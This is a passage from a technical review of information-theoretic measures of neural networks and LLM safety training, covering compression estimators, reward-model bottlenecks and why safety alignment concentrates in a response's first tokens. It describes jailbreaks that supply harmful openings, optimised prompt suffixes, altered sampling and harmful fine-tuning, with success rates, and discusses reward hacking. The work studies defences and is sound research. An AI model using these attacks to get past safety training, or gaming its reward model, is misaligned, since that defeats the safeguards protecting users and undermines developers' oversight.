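In ordinary networks without noise, the entropy of the binned states rose and fell with the clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier experiments had measured clustering, not a loss of information. However, the method stops working in wide layers. In a network for handwritten digits, even with only two bins per neuron, almost all of the 10,000 test images each had a different combination of bins throughout training. The entropy estimate therefore stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits, even though the network's representations of images of the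 same digit were moving closer together.

### Exact information in eight-bit networks

Lorenzen and colleagues removed estimation error in another way. They rounded every activation to one of 256 values during training, so the network itself computed with the rounded numbers. Two inputs with the same rounded state therefore produce the same activations in every later layer. Because there were only 4,096 inputs, they could list all the states and calculate the information exactly.

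They trained 50 tanh networks and 50 ReLU networks on the original task. In both kinds of network, the output layer went through a fitting phase and then a compression phase. With tanh, the last hidden layer also compressed, while earlier hidden layers kept nearly all the information throughout. With ReLU, no hidden layer compressed. The original finding was therefore not purely an artifact of binning, but the critics were right that it depends on the activation function.

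The same paper shows how much the estimates depended on binning. When Lorenzen and colleagues binned ordinary tanh networks after training, the estimated information about the input rose as they increased the number of bins from 30 to 256. For ReLU networks with 30 bins, the estimates violated the data processing inequality, with some later layers appearing to hold more label information than earlier ones. Rounding activations to 16 values during training gave results similar to coarse binning, but the networks fitted the data less well. This suggests that coarse binning discards differences between activations that the network needs to fit the data.

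A ReLU network trained on handwritten digits showed small compression phases when each image had to pass through a layer of two neurons. This network was about 90% accurate, while networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95%. In these more accurate networks, the measured information about the input stayed at its maximum in every layer except the last, so the measure could not track changes in the earlier layers.

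### What the dispute settled

Geiger's review lists 20 studies that tracked networks in the information plane. Lorenzen and colleagues count six that observed compression, five that did not, and nine with mixed results. Six of the 20 argued against a causal link between compression and generalisation. Geiger finds the evidence against such a link more convincing than the evidence for it.

The studies did not all measure the same thing, so counting those on each side can't settle the question. Geiger argues that results from different estimators are not comparable, even when their charts have the same axis labels. One study might find that a layer compresses when measured with fixed bins, while another finds that it does not when the bins adapt to each epoch, and both could be correct.

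In a deterministic network with unlimited precision, the exact mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is infinite or constant, so a falling estimate usually reflects the layer's activations moving closer together relative to the bins or noise used in the estimate. The estimate can fall even without random training updates. Networks can generalise well without compressing their hidden layers, and compression doesn't always prevent overfitting.

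It is still unclear whether clustering by class helps a network generalise. Geiger finds it plausible that such clustering is sufficient for good classification, but not that it is necessary. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy wrote in 2020 that no rigorous connection was known between the binned estimate and generalisation error. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) has since proved that controlling the information bottleneck is one way to control generalisation error. A network can still generalise in another way, as the constrained tanh network did.

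Label information has a better record as a warning sign. In several studies in Geiger's review, its estimate on held-out data rose and then fell as a network began to overfit. Test accuracy can also reveal overfitting, and it doesn't require an estimator.

### Reading a fall after safety training

Researchers have since reported similar phases in large language models. A developer might well see the estimated information a model retains about its input fall during safety training, but that fall could have opposite causes.

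Suppose a developer measures 1,000 different prompts, half of them harmful, and each prompt's hidden state starts in its own bin, so the estimated input information is 9.97 bits. Training then pulls the hidden states into two clusters, each small enough to fit in one bin. In one model, the clusters separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, while in another they separate prompts that contain the word "bomb" from those that don't. If half the prompts contain the word, as in the earlier trigger-word example, the estimate falls to 1 bit in both models.

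Label information would distinguish these two models on those prompts, because one would have 1 bit and the other 0.71. But if the word appeared in every harmful prompt and in no harmless one, as it might in a narrow training set, both models would have the same label information too. A model that relied completely on a shortcut would show strong compression.

The amount of training data makes a fall in input information still harder to interpret. When Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks on 85% of all possible inputs, the layers gained information about the label during compression, but when they trained on 5%, the layers lost it. No safety dataset covers anywhere near 85% of the harmful requests people could write.

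Before interpreting a fall in measured information, a developer could check whether it persists with a different bin width or noise level, and whether it only reflects hidden states shrinking or saturating. It would also help to measure information about a particular irrelevant feature, such as which dataset a prompt came from. In the experiment with 70 irrelevant inputs, information about those inputs fell even though the total information about the input did not.

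In all of these experiments, the test data came from the same source as the training data. Test accuracy therefore gives little indication of how a model will handle harmful requests of an unfamiliar form, so even a reliable link between compression and test accuracy would not answer the main safety question.

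## Information measurements on large language models

The networks in the information bottleneck dispute had as few as 4,096 possible inputs, so researchers could run all of them through the network. A language model has far too many possible prompts for that, and the original binning method needs too much memory. Conklin and colleagues give the example of OLMo2 32B, an open model with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per token in each layer. With 50 bins, the method would need 50 times as much memory as the hidden states. They used a less demanding estimator instead, which let them measure dozens of open models.

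The researchers wanted to know whether language models compress their input during training, and whether the amount of information in a model's hidden states predicts how well it performs. Neither question is about safety, but the estimator accepts any label, so a developer could use it to measure how much information the hidden states contain about harm.

### The soft-entropy estimator

Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, introduced the soft-entropy estimator, which uses random directions in place of bins. It works in six steps:

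1. Divide each hidden-state vector by its length, so that it lies on a sphere of radius 1.
2. Pick 100 points on the sphere at random. Each one defines a direction from the centre.
3. Take the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and each direction. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
4. Divide the 100 cosines by a small number called the temperature, ε, and apply softmax. This gives 100 positive weights that add up to one, with the largest weights on the nearest directions.
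5. Average the weights over every token in the sample and compute the entropy of the result.
6. Repeat step 5 separately for the tokens with each label. Average these entropies, weighted by how common each label is, and subtract that average from the entropy in step 5.

The result is the estimated mutual information between the label and the hidden state. Conklin and colleagues divide it by log 100, the largest possible entropy over 100 directions, and average it over all layers. A two-valued safety label has at most one bit of entropy, and log₂ 100 is 6.64, so its estimate could not exceed about 0.15 on this scale.

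The temperature has to suit the width of the model. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given vector, so all 100 cosines are close to zero. At a fixed temperature, the weights in a wide model would therefore look nearly uniform. Conklin and colleagues correct for this by setting the temperature to roughly

ε ≈ 1 / √(2d ln 100)

where d is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions this is about 0.005. The cosines typically differ from zero by about 0.016, so after the division they differ by about 3, and this figure is the same for any width.

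The labels are also approximate. The true input at any point is all the preceding text, but most long passages occur only once, so there is nothing to average in step 6. Conklin and colleagues instead use the last one to four tokens, ending with the current one, as the input X. The output Y is the same number of tokens after the current one. Their "input information" therefore measures how strongly hidden states reflect those last few tokens, which is much narrower than information about the whole prompt.

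### Compression during pre-training

The developers of OLMo2 published copies of the model from many points in its training. Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 web texts through each copy and plotted the two quantities in the information plane. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the following tokens rose first. Then, as the model's prediction loss began to level off, information about the current token slowly fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported the same sequence in their small tanh networks.

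The pattern appeared with 50 directions instead of 100, with texts from two other datasets, and with all four label widths. However, when the label was three or four tokens long, information about the following text also fell during the second phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest that preceding and following passages are too similar for a model to compress one and keep the other.

The 32B model had the same two phases, but the 1B model completed only the first, then oscillated without lasting compression. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress data this complex. Their results for Pythia, an older family trained on less than a tenth as much text, complicate this explanation, because the 1.4B model compressed while the 6.9B model was still gaining information late in training. They attribute the difference to the amount of training data. That is plausible,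 but it means that the presence or absence of a compression phase is hard to interpret without details of how the model was trained.

They also describe the larger models as approaching optimal compression. They measure this with a ratio they call optimality:

optimality = I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z)

A ratio of 1 means that the hidden states hold as much information about the following tokens as about the recent ones. Calling this optimal assumes that I(Y;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Z). Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the true limit may be stricter, but it was impractical to compute for large vocabularies. When X is only the current token, even the looser limit is unproven, because the hidden state can use earlier tokens to predict the next one. A few models exceeded the limit when the labels were four tokens long, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

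### Information and benchmark scores in 47 models

Next, they compared 47 open models from six families. For each model, they averaged the scores on six benchmarks covering expert knowledge, reasoning, competition mathematics and following precise instructions. They also measured preference information using 10,000 examples from Tulu, a dataset that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. The label records which of the two responses is in the model's input.

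| Measure | Rank correlation with average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token ("expressivity") | 0.08 |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The estimates for the first three measures come from general web text, so the correlation for optimality isn't a result of measuring the models on the benchmarks. The correlation for preference information is strong. If the 47 models were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 0.6 to 0.86. But models in the same family share data and training methods, so the real uncertainty is larger.

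On instruction-following alone, performance had almost no correlation with optimality (0.07) and a moderate correlation with preference information (0.39). Instruction-following is the benchmark closest to what developers teach after pre-training, so the weaker result matters more for safety than the 0.76.

Conklin and colleagues also compared Llama and Gemma models before and after post-training, the stage that normally includes safety training. Llama and Gemma 3 models consistently had more preference information after post-training, but earlier versions of Gemma had no significant pattern. Post-training barely changed the information about the input in either family. If that holds generally, developers who use input information to look for overfit safety learning are relying on a measure that safety training hardly changes.

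Conklin and colleagues estimate the entropy of a model's hidden states on a particular sample of text. They present this estimate as useful for comparing models, and do not claim that it measures the entropy of the true distribution of hidden states. They propose using the measures to decide when to stop training or which version of a model to keep, but leave testing both ideas to future work.

### Label information through a noisy channel

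For a given hidden state, the 100 weights from step 4 can be treated as the probabilities of picking each direction at random. With a safety label, the soft-entropy estimate is exactly the mutual information between the label and the picked direction in that sample. The random choice acts as a noisy channel, which by the data processing inequality can only lose information the hidden state carries about the label.

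The amount lost depends on the angles between hidden states. In a small version with two opposite directions, half the prompts are harmful and all produce one hidden state, while the other half are harmless and all produce another, so the true label information is always one bit. The table shows the estimate in bits before any rescaling.

| Cosines with the first direction (harmful, harmless) | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
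|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

Cosines of 0.1 and −0.1 arise when the two hidden states share a large component and differ only slightly in one direction. Adding the same vector to every hidden state can therefore reduce the estimate to almost nothing, although anyone could subtract the vector again. The calibration formula doesn't prevent this, because it adjusts for the number of dimensions and not for where the hidden states lie. The estimator also does not account for vector length, so its estimate of label information would be zero if harmful prompts produced vectors in the same direction as harmless ones but twice as long.

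Where the injectivity theorem holds, exact label information is the same for every model, so differences in the estimate reflect how far apart each model places the labelled groups. But a model can use a shortcut to place the groups far apart.

The estimator can rank a less informative representation above a more informative one. In a hypothetical example, one representation records only whether a prompt contains the word "bomb", which agrees with the safety label for 95% of prompts. Prompts with and without the word have cosines of 1 and −1. A second representation separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, but with cosines of 0.5 and −0.5. At a temperature of 0.5, the estimates are 0.65 bits for the first and 0.47 bits for the second, although the true values are 0.71 bits and 1 bit.

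Another problem with preference information is that the label does not reflect only safety. Conklin and colleagues note that people often preferred a Tulu response because it was more relevant or more correct. A model that represents the difference between right and wrong arithmetic can therefore score well without representing harm. The label may also reflect style. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), points out that people tend to choose more detailed responses, which are usually longer, so length can become a proxy for quality.

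None of the six benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, or whether its refusals carry over to unfamiliar kinds of requests. A correlation across finished models also can't show that preference information causes good performance, because a developer with more computing power and better data would probably produce a model that scores higher and separates good responses from bad ones more clearly. Conklin and colleagues also calculated correlations that hold the number of parameters fixed, which helps, but this doesn't control for the quality of the data.

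A direct test for safety would keep the base model fixed, vary only the safety training, and check whether the estimate predicts refusals on shifted data. The estimate would also have to predict refusals better than simply trying some reworded requests.

### Safety peaks and what they measure

*SafeWork-R1* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, applies an information measure directly to safety. It describes a model that reasons in writing about text and images before it answers. The model gave safe and suitable responses 89.2% of the time on average across four benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for the model it was trained from.

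To look for an internal explanation, the researchers estimated the mutual information between a model's hidden state at each token of its response and a reference answer. They collected the reference answers by putting safety-related questions to GPT-4o and keeping the answers that their own automated judge rated safe.

The estimate rose sharply at certain tokens, which the researchers call "Safety MI Peaks". The words at these peaks included "Remember", "Avoid", "Legal" and "Unauthorized". In a 7B model, training for safe and concise reasoning made such words more common at the peaks and "However" and "But" less common. They conclude that safety considerations had become more integrated into the model's hidden states.

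The method comes from *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which found similar peaks in models solving mathematics problems, often at words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "So". Because mutual information is hard to estimate in high dimensions, the paper instead uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which checks whether items that are similar in one respect are also similar in another.

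HSIC starts from n pairs of vectors. A kernel scores the similarity of two vectors, here with

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth, σ, sets how close counts as similar. One n × n table, K, holds the similarities among the first members of the pairs, and another, L, holds those among the second members. The estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

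where H is a matrix that subtracts row and column averages. The result is large when the same pairs are similar in both tables. With this kernel, the true value is zero only if the two variables are independent.

HSIC and mutual information have to agree only at zero. Elsewhere, a higher HSIC can go with less mutual information. For example, suppose Z is an exact copy of X, and X takes k equally likely values that are all far apart. HSIC is then (k − 1)/k². With two values, HSIC is 0.25 and the mutual information is 1 bit. With 100 values, HSIC drops to about 0.01 and the mutual information rises to 6.64 bits.

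Qian and colleagues also never define n, so it is unclear what the n pairs are. They took hidden states from the last layer for 100 mathematics problems. If the pairs were the 100 problems, each token position would have one value for the whole set, but the paper plots a separate curve for each problem. If there were only one pair, the hidden state at one token and the reference answer for that problem, the formula would divide by zero. The pairs might instead be the individual coordinates of the two vectors. HSIC would then measure whether coordinates with similar values in one vector also have similar values in the other, not how hidden states vary with answers across problems.

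Accuracy also depends on n. *HIDE and Seek* (2025), which uses HSIC to detect made-up statements, describes this version of the formula as biased and notes that the unbiased version needs at least four samples.

The kernel never exceeds 1, so the value this formula gives cannot exceed 1 for any n. But Qian and colleagues report average values from 1.3 to 4.0 for models based on Qwen, so their calculation must have included some rescaling or other step that the formula leaves out. *SafeWork-R1* cites the method without giving the number of samples or the bandwidth.

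Qian and colleagues support their interpretation with two theorems about the probability that a model answers wrongly. If A is the correct answer and h₁ to h_T are the hidden states for the T tokens of the response, the theorems are equivalent to

error ≥ [H(A) − I(A; h₁, …, h_T) − H(error)] / log(number of possible answers − 1)

error ≤ ½ [H(A) − I(A; h₁, …, h_T)]

Here H(error) is the entropy of whether the answer is wrong. More information about the answer lowers both limits. But the limits do not carry over to HSIC, which isn't in bits and can fall when mutual information rises, so they don't show that the peaks make a correct answer more likely. The proof of the upper limit also assumes that the model always chooses the most probable answer given its hidden states, but a real model can have the information and still answer wrongly.

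If the map from text to hidden states is injective, the exact mutual information between the hidden state and the reference answer is the same at every token. Each hidden state identifies the prompt and everything the model has written so far, but once the prompt is known, the model's own words add no information about a reference answer that someone else wrote separately. Any peak must therefore come from how the hidden states are arranged.

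The arrangement of the vectors can affect HSIC in ways unrelated to the answer. If σ is much larger than the distances between the vectors, doubling the length of all the vectors on one side makes HSIC about four times as large without changing the information. Peaks could therefore appear at particular words because the hidden states there are longer.

Some peaks may also be noise. Qian and colleagues count a value as a peak if it exceeds the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. Independent values from a normal distribution pass this test 0.35% of the time. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, peaks made up 0.51% of tokens, or about 2.6 per response, compared with the 1.8 expected from such noise. In the other five models, they made up between 1.1% and 4.8%, which this kind of noise does not explain.

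Qian and colleagues also tested whether the words at the peaks matter. When they stopped models from generating these words, accuracy in mathematics fell considerably. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens had little effect. This is better evidence than the theorems. However, tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of many thousands will mostly be ones that a model rarely uses in mathematics, and they do not mention matching the two sets by frequency. *SafeWork-R1* reports how often safety words occur at the peaks but does not report an experiment that blocks them.

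A simpler explanation for the safety peaks is that the model and the reference answers use the same cautious phrases. The SafeWork-R1 paper reports that its model adds more warnings than other models, and that some of its responses contained harmful content that the automated judge did not rate as very harmful. A model that says "remember to stay safe" and then gives dangerous instructions could produce peaks at the warning. Measuring the same responses against unsafe reference answers on the same topics would help test this explanation, especially if the unsafe answers included similar warnings.

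### Bottlenecks in reward models

Some researchers impose compression during training instead of only measuring it. Most of this work concerns reward models, the networks that score responses during reinforcement learning. A language model can learn to exploit faults in these scores, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the reward model gives long answers higher scores, the language model learns to write long answers whether or not they are good.

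Miao and colleagues designed InfoRM in 2024 to prevent this. It turns the reward model's hidden state into a noisy vector and computes the score from that vector alone. Training rewards correct predictions of human preferences and penalises the information the vector holds about the input. Because the noise is part of the network, the score cannot use the detail that the penalty removes.

Miao and colleagues also found a possible warning sign of reward hacking. Responses that exploited the reward model tended to be outliers among the noisy vectors, far from the responses the language model gave before reinforcement learning. The researchers developed an index of this separation, which developers could use to decide when to intervene. The index measures distance, so it does not depend on an accurate estimate of mutual information. It could still miss a hacked response that resembles ordinary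 ones, or flag a good response that differs from earlier ones.

Li and colleagues object that general compression cannot guarantee that a particular bias is removed, because the objective does not specify which bias to remove. The trigger-word example shows when this matters. Suppose a model maximises the information it keeps about the label minus 0.2 times the information it keeps about the input. Half the prompts are harmful, half contain the word "bomb", and the word's presence matches the harmful label 95% of the time.

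| What the representation records | Label information (bits) | Input information (bits) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| The word | 0.71 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Both | 1 | 1.29 | 0.74 |

The objective favours recording harm alone, so here the bottleneck removes the shortcut. But if the word appeared in every harmful training prompt and in no harmless one, recording the word and recording harm would both score 0.80. The penalty would not favour either, and the word is probably easier to learn.

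Li and colleagues instead train the reward model to predict preferences while penalising the information its hidden states hold about a bias the developer names, such as length, flattery or formatting. They estimate this information with CLUB, which uses a learned network, and they retrain that network throughout because the estimate is reliable only while the network is accurate. They report that the method reduces the chosen bias and improves the language models trained with the resulting rewards.

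Penalizing a classifier for using a known shortcut can also cause errors. If the presence of the word "bomb" matches whether a prompt is harmful 95% of the time, a perfect harm classifier's predictions share 0.71 bits of information with the word's presence. A penalty that reduced this to zero on the same prompts would force the classifier to make mistakes. Developers can avoid this problem by using prompts in which the word is equally common in the harmful and harmless groups, but they have to know about the word to collect them.

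In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla (2026) examined what a bottleneck removes. They trained reward models on safety-related preferences with different penalties, then used sparse autoencoders to break the representations before and after the bottleneck into separate features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes each hidden state with a small number of features from a large set. The features that Liu and Shukla classed as spurious disappeared after the bottleneck, while features related to safety survived but became weaker.

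The compressed models also lost general ability. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the best compressed model had a lower average score than an ordinary reward model. Liu and Shukla describe them as specialised safety auditors that are worse at judging responses in general.

This is stronger evidence about compression than the correlations across finished models, because the researchers changed the penalty themselves. It suggests that a bottleneck can partly remove shortcuts but also weakens other abilities. The findings depend on how well the autoencoders isolate features and on which features the researchers class as spurious. A feature that seems to disappear may remain in a form the autoencoder does not recover. Also, a reward model only scores responses, so removing a shortcut from it does not prove that the language model trained on its scores will refuse harmful requests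 that take a new form.

Compression is much weaker as a diagnostic tool. The same penalty eliminated spurious features and weakened safety features, and both changes can lower input information. A developer who saw only the lower total could not tell how much of each kind of feature had been lost. Liu and Shukla could tell because they examined the features individually.

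## Token-by-token divergence between safety-trained and base models

A language model computes its output probabilities explicitly, so a researcher who can run both a base model and its safety-trained version can calculate the divergence between their predictions directly. By contrast, the information in a hidden state is hard to estimate because nobody knows the probability distribution of hidden states.

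### Computing the profile

When both models receive the same prompt and the same first t − 1 tokens of a response, the divergence between their predictions for token t is

D_t = Σ p_trained(v) log₂ [p_trained(v) / p_base(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This needs no critic, bins or shuffled pairs. The limit that McAllester and Stratos proved does not apply either, because it concerns distributions known only through samples. The one thing left to sample is the set of prompts and responses. If D_t varies between 330 prompts with a standard deviation of 2 bits, the standard error of its average is only 0.11 bits. Plotting the average against t gives the divergence profile.

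Suppose that at the first position the base model starts a refusal with probability 5% and the safety-trained model does so with probability 99%. Treating "refuse" and "comply" as the only two outcomes gives

D = 0.99 log₂ (0.99/0.05) + 0.01 log₂ (0.01/0.95) = 4.2 bits

The divergence at a single token measures how much the output changes at that position, which is different from the number of bits needed to specify aligned behaviour.

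The full calculation also counts differences in wording. If the base model splits its refusals evenly between "I" and "Sorry", and the trained model always uses "I", the divergence rises by 0.99 bits, to 5.2, although the trained model's refusal rate is the same in both calculations.

The researcher also has to choose where the responses come from. If the safety-trained model generates them, the average values of D_t add up to the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. For responses from any other source, each D_t is still exact, but the sum no longer measures that divergence.

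### Divergence concentrated in the opening

Safety-trained models rarely write harmful answers, so Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo answer their 330 harmful instructions. They ran these answers through the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. For both models, the two versions diverged much more at the first few tokens than later. The researchers describe this as the models spending most of a KL "budget" on the opening.

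Another of their experiments shows why changing the opening is enough in ordinary use. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its responses to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base model's response with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful output fell from 69% to 2%, and the Gemma base model's rate fell from 85% to 1%. In ordinary text, the thing refused rarely follows a refusal. The base models had already learned that pattern, so safety training only had to make the opening likely.

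The weakness appears when a response starts some other way. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero, but gives the rest a probability of one if that token is already present. The full answer then has zero probability, but anyone who can supply the first token gets the rest.

To fix this, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of refusals to harmful requests. Half the time the refusal came at the start, as usual, and half the time it came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also included harmless instructions, paired with the original model's answers, to keep its other behaviour the same. Divergence from the base model rose at later token positions, and attacks succeeded less often.

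| Type of attack | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised text added to the prompt (two test sets) | 36.5 and 65.6 | 18.4 and 19.0 |
| Altered sampling settings (two test sets) | 54.9 and 84.3 | 11.3 and 1.0 |

On a general test of instruction-following, the model's win rate against a reference model slipped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

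The attacks in the first two rows are close to what the model was trained on. The other two rows are better evidence for the diagnosis, because the fine-tuning included no such attacks. But the fine-tuning examples both taught the model to recover and raised the late divergence, so the experiment can't establish that late divergence would correlate with robustness in a model trained another way.

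Qi and colleagues also tested the effect of protecting the opening tokens during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they used a loss that strongly constrained changes to the first five tokens and only weakly constrained changes to later ones, the rate rose to only 4.6%. This suggests that most of this model's safety behaviour did depend on the opening tokens.

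### Harm as a martingale

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that a shallow profile is what the usual training objective asks for, so better optimisation would not remove it. The objective to minimise is

λ × expected harm + D(trained‖base)

where harm is a score between 0 and 1 for a complete response, and λ sets how much avoiding harm matters compared with staying close to the base model.

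Let h_t be the expected harm after t tokens, averaged over all the ways the model might continue. Each new token can move h_t up or down, but its average next value always equals its current value, like the wealth of a gambler in a fair game. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. Young defines the harm information at position t as the average squared change:

I_t = E[(h_t − h_{t−1})²]

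Changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so the values of I_t add up to the total variance of harm.

For example, suppose a model opens half its responses with a refusal, which is always safe, and half with compliance. After a compliant opening, the second token determines whether the response is harmful, which it is 80% of the time. Expected harm starts at 0.4, and the first token moves it to 0 or 0.8, so I₁ is 0.4², or 0.16. The second token changes expected harm only after a compliant opening, so I₂ is half of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.08. Later tokens don't change it, so their positions have zero harm information. I₁ and I₂ therefore add up to 0.24, the variance of an outcome that is harmful 40% of the time.

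Despite its name, harm information is a variance, not a mutual information. In the example the two roughly agree, since the mutual information between harm and each token is 0.61 bits at the first position and 0.36 bits at the second. But they can disagree completely. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and one leads to a harm score of 0.5 while the other leads to 0 or 1 with equal odds. Expected harm is 0.5 after either token, so harm information is zero, but the token carries one bit of mutual information about the score. Variance suits Young's purpose because the objective contains only average harm, so it does not favor either token.

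Young proves that the training signal from harm at position t is the covariance between h_t and the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen token. This covariance is zero if every possible token leaves expected harm unchanged. The harm horizon is the last position at which harm is still undecided, and training to reduce harm provides no signal beyond it. Up to the horizon, the signal is at most a multiple of the square root of I_t. At the optimum, the KL divergence at position t is at most of order λ² × I_t.

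This last result assumes that λ is small and that the model has separate parameters for each position, but actual safety training makes large changes. Under Young's objective, moving from 5% to 99% refusals at the first position takes a λ of about 7.5. The approximation then gives a divergence of 1.9 bits, less than half the exact 4.2. Raising λ further increases the approximation without limit, while the exact value can't pass 4.3 bits, the divergence of a model that always refuses. The zero-gradient result doesn't depend on a small λ.

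Young's divergence is also an average over responses the model itself would write, whereas Qi and colleagues measured divergence inside another model's harmful answers. Training changes how often each response occurs, which affects Young's average. If compliant openings in the example fall from 50% to 1%, harm information at the second position drops from 0.08 to 0.0016, even though the second token still decides the outcome after a compliant opening. Safety training on a model's own responses could therefore remain shallow because earlier tokens have already settled whether the response is harmful or, as Qi and colleagues suggested, because the model rarely reaches positions where this is still undecided.

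The theory also treats harm as a fixed, known function and applies to only one prompt at a time. Young notes that a model could be deeply aligned on its training prompts but shallowly aligned on new ones, which matters most when the data differ from the training distribution.

Young's proposed remedy penalises the model at every position, including after harmful text, for having a low probability of starting a refusal. Beyond the harm horizon, the ideal solution adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of refusing. For example, adding 5 raises a 1% chance to 60%. This offers an explanation for why the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues work, but the remedy also increases the total divergence from the base model.

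### Later profiles offered as evidence of depth

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used a related profile to argue that their training method affects tokens further into the response. They took three open models whose safety training had been removed and trained them on pairs of safe and unsafe responses with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the safe response and lowers that of the unsafe one, relative to a fixed reference model. Their version presents the pairs from easy to hard in three stages, and the model trained in each stage becomes the reference for the next.

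They measured suppression, the fall in the log-probability of each next token in an unsafe response, and averaged it over 200 unsafe responses held out from the training dataset. At positions 20 to 100, mean suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. Attacks that supply the opening of the response succeeded 45% of the time after standard DPO and 23% after the curriculum, averaged over the three models. On three sets of harmful requests from other sources, the rate of harmful responses fell from 23.5% to 9.9%.

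Suppression measures a single token's drop in probability, so it can keep rising after the KL divergence has almost stopped rising. In the worked example, compliance fell from 95% to 1%, a suppression of 6.6 bits. Cutting compliance further to 0.1% raises suppression to 9.9 bits but moves the KL divergence only from 4.2 to 4.3. If Kumar and colleagues used natural logarithms, a suppression of 3.3 means a token became about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 means about 8,100 times less likely. A reader can't tell from either figure whether the lost probability went to a refusal, a rewording or nonsense.

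Updating the reference model may account for part of the increase, because each stage penalises only departures from the previous stage's model, so the final model can move further from where it began. An earlier method, Curri-DPO, also updates the reference model but shuffles the examples within each stage, and the same attack succeeded against it 35% of the time. A suppression profile for Curri-DPO would help separate the effect of the updates from the effect of the ordering.

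These results are hard to reconcile with Young's conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment. The DPO loss includes every token of a stored unsafe response, so late tokens receive a training signal even when the first few already determine that the response is harmful. Young treats DPO as optimising the same objective as reinforcement learning. This holds for the ideal solution, but a model trained for a finite number of steps on stored responses may not reach it.

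Divergence that fades later in the response can also accompany strong safety. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to assess the user's intent, state a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. It compares the model before and after this training, under the same system prompt. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision, and then faded. Yet training raised the average rate of safe responses to multi-turn attacks from 66% to 90% on Llama-3.1-8B, in the version where a simple rule checks the stated decision. Over-refusal also rose, from 8% to 20% on a standard test.

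The location of the peak helps to choose between two explanations of shallowness. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) attribute it to position. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence everything after them, while the signal decays at later positions. In *ShallowDefend* the peak was near the decision, where the rule determines the reward, rather than at the first token. Young's theory predicts this, but the decision still comes before the reply, so position could also have a milder effect.

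### Whether the profile predicts robustness

None of these papers tests whether a model's profile predicts how often attacks succeed across a range of independently trained models. Kumar and colleagues come closest. They trained every model with three random seeds, and the curriculum produced more late suppression and more robustness than standard DPO in all three model families. But the profiles cover only two training methods, so any other difference between them could explain why late suppression and robustness increased together.

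Bach and colleagues changed how the divergence varies across a response without retraining the model. At each step, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model preferred more than the safety-trained model did, in proportion to the difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence originally fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to 0.5 by the twentieth token; with the intervention, it fell from 10 to 6. The success rate of attacks that supplied the first four tokens of the response fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most general benchmark scores changed by no more than two points.

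This makes it more plausible that sustained divergence can protect a model, at least when it exaggerates the changes that safety training had already made. But large late divergence is not necessarily protective. In *ShallowDefend*, the system prompt alone kept the untrained model's predictions far from those of the unprompted base model throughout the response, yet the untrained Llama-3.1-8B's rate of safe responses was 66% with the prompt, compared with 60% without it.

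A developer can also measure the weakness directly with a simple behavioural test, by supplying harmful openings of different lengths and counting how often the model recovers. This test needs no base model. The divergence profile would be a useful addition if it could predict failures under attacks that the developer had not yet tried.

### Style, length and the cue for refusal

Llama-2-7B-Chat's developers trained it for safety, but also to hold a conversation, follow instructions and format its answers, and each of these changes adds to its divergence from Llama-2-7B. Kumar and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in this respect, because the only difference between their before and after models was training on safety pairs.

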